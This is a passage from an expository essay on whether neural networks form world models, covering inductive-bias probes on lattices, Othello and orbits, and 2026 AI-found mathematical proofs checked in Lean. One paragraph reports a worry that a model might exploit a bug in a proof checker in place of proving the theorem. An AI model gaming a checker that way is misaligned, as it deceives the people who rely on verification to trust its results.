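The probe gives each state a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune the model on a few labelled inputs, record its predictions for other inputs, and repeat this with new random labels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that input $x$ leads to, and let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two measures are

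$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB measures how often two inputs in different states get different predictions.

Suppose there are two pads and four inputs. "Stay" and "right, left" both leave the frog on pad 1, while "right" and "right, stay" leave it on pad 2. The model learns the labels for "stay" and "right, stay" and has to predict the labels for the other two inputs. Each group of four digits in the table gives the model's predictions for the inputs in the order above, and the column headings give the labels of pads 1 and 2.

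| How the model predicts | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the frog's position | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| By the number of calls | 0000 | 0101 | 1010 | 1111 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| By tossing a coin | random | random | random | random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB without learning anything about the pads. A model that answers at random has as good a D-IB as the model that tracks the frog. Only the model that tracks the frog does well on both measures. That model's D-IB is 0.5 because the two pads get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect score is 1.

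Orbital states vary continuously, so the researchers compared how similar the predictions for different states were with how similar they should have been. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a different linear function of the state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

### Lily pads and Othello boards

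The researchers also used the probe on five kinds of network trained to predict the frog's calls or Othello moves. The networks did well with two or three pads but did worse as the number of pads rose to five. The table shows the rescaled scores for the transformer and for the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The "from scratch" networks were not trained to predict moves before they learned the probe's labels.

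| Network | Five pads, R-IB | Five pads, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM from scratch | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the trained networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly. But learning Othello moves didn't help the transformer on either measure, even though interventions on a similar network showed that it uses an internal board to choose its moves. A network may therefore use a representation in one task without relying on it to learn another.

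A different adaptation test on Othello gave much better results. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to answer questions about the board. The transformer trained on moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. It also did better at identifying whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, scoring 96.5% against 85.5%. So learning to predict moves did help the transformer with new tasks.

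One likely reason for the difference is that the probe labels whole boards at random. Encoding the colours of individual squares helps a network count discs, but it doesn't help with random labels unless the network also treats different move orders that lead to the same board as equivalent. Networks with better probe scores did tend to answer the board questions more accurately, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96, though the comparison included few networks.

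The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves. With five pads, all three calls are legal on each of the middle pads, so a network can always predict a legal call without telling those pads apart. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for states with the same legal moves and states with different ones. On the lattice, the transformer scored 0.63 for states with the same legal moves and 0.71 for states with different ones. On Othello, it scored 0.46 and 0.63. All five kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole Othello board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

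This is good evidence that the networks tend to group states by legal moves, but they didn't do so entirely. If they had, states that share legal moves would have scored 0. On the lattice, confusion between nearby pads could also explain part of the gap, because pads with the same legal calls are 1.3 places apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pads with different ones. Comparing only neighbouring pads would separate the two explanations.

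### Fine-tuning and the choice of state

Fine-tuning may fail to draw on something the network already represents. The network could compute a force while predicting a position and might still learn an unrelated cue when fine-tuned on a few new labels. Vafa and colleagues chose this kind of test because people adapt foundation models to new tasks. The result matters for that reason, but the test measures only what the network readily reuses.

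The amount of fine-tuning data also affects the scores. As the number of labelled Othello examples rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. With very few examples, the transformer was apparently closer to the model that always answers 0.

Another objection is that the researchers chose how to describe the state. This matters little for lattices and Othello, where the measures depend only on which inputs share a state, but it matters more for orbits. If the star's mass is known, the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it describe an orbit as completely as position and velocity do. But a linear function of position and velocity can be a complicated function of those quantities, so a network with an excellent Keplerian model could do badly on the probe. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method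 can only test for a world model that someone has specified in advance.

### Changing the encoding and the memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only roughly. When they used its representations of the bins to redraw a circular orbit, they got four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't recover positions accurately will have trouble calculating $r$, let alone $1/r^2$. But the original network might have stored positions in a form that their linear method missed, and its accurate predictions suggest that it had some way of handling them.

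They then trained new transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up at first and sent planets into the sun or off to infinity, but adding random noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could explain:

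| Positions the network could see | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

A simple equation helps to explain the result. If a planet's position is $\mathbf{r}(t)$ and its acceleration is $\mathbf{a}(t)$, then for a short interval $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) + \mathbf{a}(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

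A network given two positions has everything on the right-hand side of the equation except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so it almost has to compute something close to the force. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along the curve, which also gave more accurate long-range predictions.

A transformer can learn to represent forces, but Liu and colleagues made the task easier. All their orbits had the same central mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position, which the network received directly. They also had to know that two positions are enough to predict the next one. And they only probed for forces, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network could use them in a new task. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

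In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original test. They kept the 7,000 bins and a network of about the same size, but trained it on only 100,000 orbits. They then fine-tuned it with 25 known forces per orbit and scored the direction of its predicted forces on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is at right angles to the true force. The ordinary network averaged 0.34. A version that predicted movement relative to the star, and also learned how its representation of a planet should change between observations, averaged 0.54. These scores correspond to errors of roughly 70 and 57 degrees, so even the better version was far from solving the problem. The improvement also came from a single training run.

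The direction of the force should be easier to predict than its magnitude. The force points from the planet to the star, and both positions are in the input, so predicting the direction requires neither the masses nor the inverse-square law. The network's failure to predict it fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that the network has trouble recovering positions from tokens.

More accurate predictions weren't always more physically consistent, either. Christou and colleagues added a component that represents how the bodies move relative to one another, which cut the error in predicted positions by more than two thirds. But angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit, drifted more than before.

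*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another kind of network, trained on positions and velocities without physical labels, that learned a different one of Kepler's laws. The frequencies in its internal representation were inversely proportional to orbit size raised to the power 1.4991, almost exactly the 1.5 in Kepler's law relating a planet's period to its distance from the Sun. That law describes the orbits themselves, so the match doesn't show that the network represents the force behind them.

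### Large language models as physicists

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit network a foundation model. The network has roughly a ten-thousandth as many parameters as the largest language models, and a larger model might succeed where it failed. Its training was also narrow, like that of the skull networks, so it didn't reward learning general principles.

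Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The models weren't told that these numbers were forces. In the published example, the number is $2.908\times10^{-5}$ when the planet is 27.0 AU from the sun. A model that recognised an inverse-square law could calculate a value of about $3.23\times10^{-5}$ for the last position, 25.6 AU away. Across five solar systems, most of the models' predictions were poor.

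Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied or to carry out hundreds of calculations correctly. The test is too small to show which, and the models are now old.

Newer tests let language models run experiments and fit formulas with software. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) placed 11 models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as gravity that weakens unusually fast or invisible particles. To pass, a model had to predict new trajectories and explain the law correctly. The strongest models passed in about half the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't give the best explanations, which is the same gap between prediction and understanding that Vafa and colleagues set out to measure.

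Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Unsatz*, tested more recent models on 80 simulated systems from fields such as mechanics and ecology. A model had to propose equations that still worked outside the range of conditions it had explored, under new interventions and over much longer periods. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 48 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 on 38. In 55% of the failures across all nine models, the model had collected enough data to fit the correct equations but had not found their form.

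Ji and colleagues also tested whether models can reuse a law in a new system. They gave a model either the equations it had written for one system or the true ones, then asked it to investigate a related system that shared a mechanism. Models with correct equations solved the related system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for models without them. When the new system lacked the shared mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, so the benefit seems to come from the shared mechanism. A large language model can therefore sometimes find a law and apply it elsewhere. But it does so by experimenting and writing out equations, whereas the orbit network had to learn the law only by predicting the next position.

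## Mathematical results that no user supplied

The researchers who built those simulated systems knew the equations in advance. In 2026, language models produced correct mathematical results that nobody had known before. Sejnowski's proposal that a model mirrors the person asking can't easily account for these results, since that person didn't have the answer. How much the results count against the proposal depends on what the person contributed.

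### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches or shrinks tiny volumes around a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points, however far apart, go to the same place.

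In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. It is a map with three inputs and three outputs:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, $xy = -3/2$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ are both −1/2, and the first output is

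$$-\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac{9}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. It reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. The credits don't show how much Alpöge guided the model. But no counterexample was known, so nobody could have given Claude the answer and Claude couldn't have memorised it. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that when its author asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days later, Claude replied that the problem was still open.

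The mathematician Terence Tao argues in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find this map. For the Jacobian determinant of three general polynomials of degree seven to be constant, up to 1,329 of its coefficients have to vanish, but the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

However, it would have been much easier to search only among maps that share this map's symmetry. Dividing $x$ by any number $\lambda$ while multiplying $y$ by $\lambda$ and $z$ by $\lambda^2$ just rescales each output. Maps with this symmetry have at most 26 nonzero coefficients, and only 36 conditions remain. It isn't clear from the finished map whether Claude used the symmetry, and choosing it would have taken some insight or luck.

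Mathematicians later found an idea that explains most of the example. The cubic $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so someone who knows which root belongs to the linear factor can keep track of it. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, which is why three points share one output. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric reason why the relevant set of pairs can be rewritten as ordinary three-dimensional space. Claude may have had the factoring idea, or it may have found a formula that people only later understood.

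### Pairs of points one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while the four corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five.

Square grids do well when there are many points. Each point in a large grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes those distances 1, so $n$ points give about $6n$ pairs one unit apart. Other distances give more pairs. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs would grow no faster than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$.

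In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements that beat this limit. The mathematician Will Sawin then raised the exponent to more than 1.014, according to an article from the Mathematical Association of America. The extra factor of $n^{0.014}$ is only about 25 even for $10^{100}$ points, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed exponent above 1. Summarised Essays' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026) names nine mathematicians who verified the proof and wrote a paper explaining it.

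The model seems to have received very little help, but the evidence about how it found the proof is incomplete. Live in the Future reports that the model's only input was a machine-written statement of the problem. The proof is public, but the newsletter Natural 20 points out that OpenAI hasn't released the exact prompts, the number of attempts or the cost, and that outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

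The MAA article attributes the success to known strategies, a lot of effort and the assumption that Erdős was wrong, a description that also fits much human research. The proof used algebraic number theory to study distances between points, and most people who had worked on the problem expected the opposite answer. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can work for longer on unpromising approaches without getting overwhelmed.

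### A faster way to connect a network

Suppose roads between four towns would cost 1 for A–B, 2 for B–C, 3 for A–C, 4 for C–D and 5 for B–D. The cheapest way to connect the towns is to build A–B, B–C and C–D, for a total of 7. Computer scientists call this the minimum spanning tree. One way to find it is to go through the roads from cheapest to most expensive, building each one unless it would complete a loop. This requires sorting the roads by cost, which takes more than linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than the size of the network.

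In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes what was known before. An algorithm that made random choices already ran in linear time. The best algorithm without random choices exceeded linear time by a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays below five for any network that could exist. Removing that factor matters little in practice, but doing so had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

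Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song showed how to find a minimum spanning tree in deterministic linear time in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

The division of labour here is unusually clear. Khanna, Putterman and Song chose the problem and could recognise a correct solution, but by their own account they didn't supply the ideas. Their account is more believable because they had good reason to claim some of the credit. It counts directly against the view that a model only mirrors its user.

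### Why generosity can't rescue a proof

People who chat with a model can read sense into a vague reply. They can be generous to a mathematical argument as well:

$$a=b \;\Rightarrow\; a^2=ab \;\Rightarrow\; (a-b)(a+b)=b(a-b) \;\Rightarrow\; a+b=b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the last equation becomes 2 = 1. The mistake is in the last step, which cancels $a-b$, which is zero. A hurried reader may miss this. A proof checker such as Lean accepts the cancellation only with a proof that $a-b$ isn't zero, and none exists here. Fluent wording doesn't affect the checker's verdict, because the program only tests whether each step follows from fixed rules.

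In November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct. It is less clear-cut evidence against the mirror than the spanning tree algorithm, because Alpöge guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

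A checker can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. If the code defines "prime" incorrectly, for example, the proof may establish something trivial. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the formal statement, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Checkers can also contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike in bugs found in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen one do this without being asked. The main protection is to run several independently written checkers. One of those used on the Riemann proof comes with its own proof that it can't accept a contradiction. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under heavy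 supervision, and Lean's official checker verified the proof.

Many AI-generated results don't come with a proof checked in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and only about 45% included Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later retracted three of the papers that lacked Lean code because of a sign error.

Some of these proofs are correct but read badly, which is the reverse of surface fluency. The October release included a proof, with Lean code, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first reaction to the text: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." Readers' goodwill can't explain why that proof seemed right.

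### Search, selection and concepts

People still chose these problems and stated them precisely. A famous conjecture is a very meaningful input, so the results don't show how a model handles a confused question. They do show that what makes an answer sensible doesn't always come from the question.

A checker also makes it possible to succeed with a model that usually fails. If each attempt has probability $p$ of being correct and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

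$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has probability $p = 0.001$ of being correct, the chance that at least one of $k = 5{,}000$ attempts is correct is over 99%. About five of the attempts would be correct, and an automated checker would pick them out. Without a checker, someone would have to find them among thousands of plausible failures. A published proof is therefore little evidence of how reliable the model is, and the same model may still get questions wrong that people find easy. Developers can also use checkers during training to reward correct answers to huge numbers of problems without human graders.

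But selecting among attempts only works if the model produces a correct one. Random strings of symbols would almost never contain a proof of an open problem, so the model's attempts must be far better than random.

Counterexamples suit this kind of search particularly well because a single object settles the question. Several experts told Scientific American that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample. By November, models were also producing proofs of general claims. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently, but according to the conjecture, no reasonably small sequence of additions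 and multiplications gives the permanent. A proof has to rule out every small calculation, so no single example could have established the conjecture. Aaronson notes that both proofs came with Lean code.

A long checked proof also requires a consistency that models lacked in the potemkin study, where they defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them. The Riemann proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026), and every definition has to work wherever the proof uses it. However, the checker may have rejected many misapplications that don't appear in the final version.

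We also can't tell from a correct proof how the model represents the concepts in it. The two networks that compute $|x|$, one with a single weight and the other with two, give identical outputs. Likewise, a model might produce the same proof using one general representation of a polynomial throughout, or many separate methods that each work in a particular kind of argument.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

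In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they aren't dismissing AI's mathematical results. But if they are right about the chasm, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well a model handles concepts such as fairness or good style, where no program can identify the correct attempts.

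The proofs offer some support for this view. Lean could check the logic of the Unique Games proof but not whether the explanation was clear, and Moshkovitz found the explanation very bad. Khanna, Putterman and Song also had to simplify and clarify the model's argument. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, thinks it may take people years to understand the new solutions.

Solving an open problem is partly open-ended, because the model has to choose which branch of mathematics to borrow from and which intermediate results are worth proving before there is a complete proof to check. A checker can reject a wrong step, but it can't make those choices. Experts also value some of the results for more than their correctness. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt calls the unit distance result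 the first autonomous AI result to be exciting in itself.

This reply works against the idea that models can only carry out routine steps. It is less effective against the chasm, because a model can try thousands of poorly chosen approaches and still get credit for the one that led to a proof. A fairer comparison would use a model's first attempt at each task, rather than the best attempt selected by a checker. Mathematicians could judge, for example, whether its first explanation of a known proof is clear, or whether its first new conjecture is worth studying.
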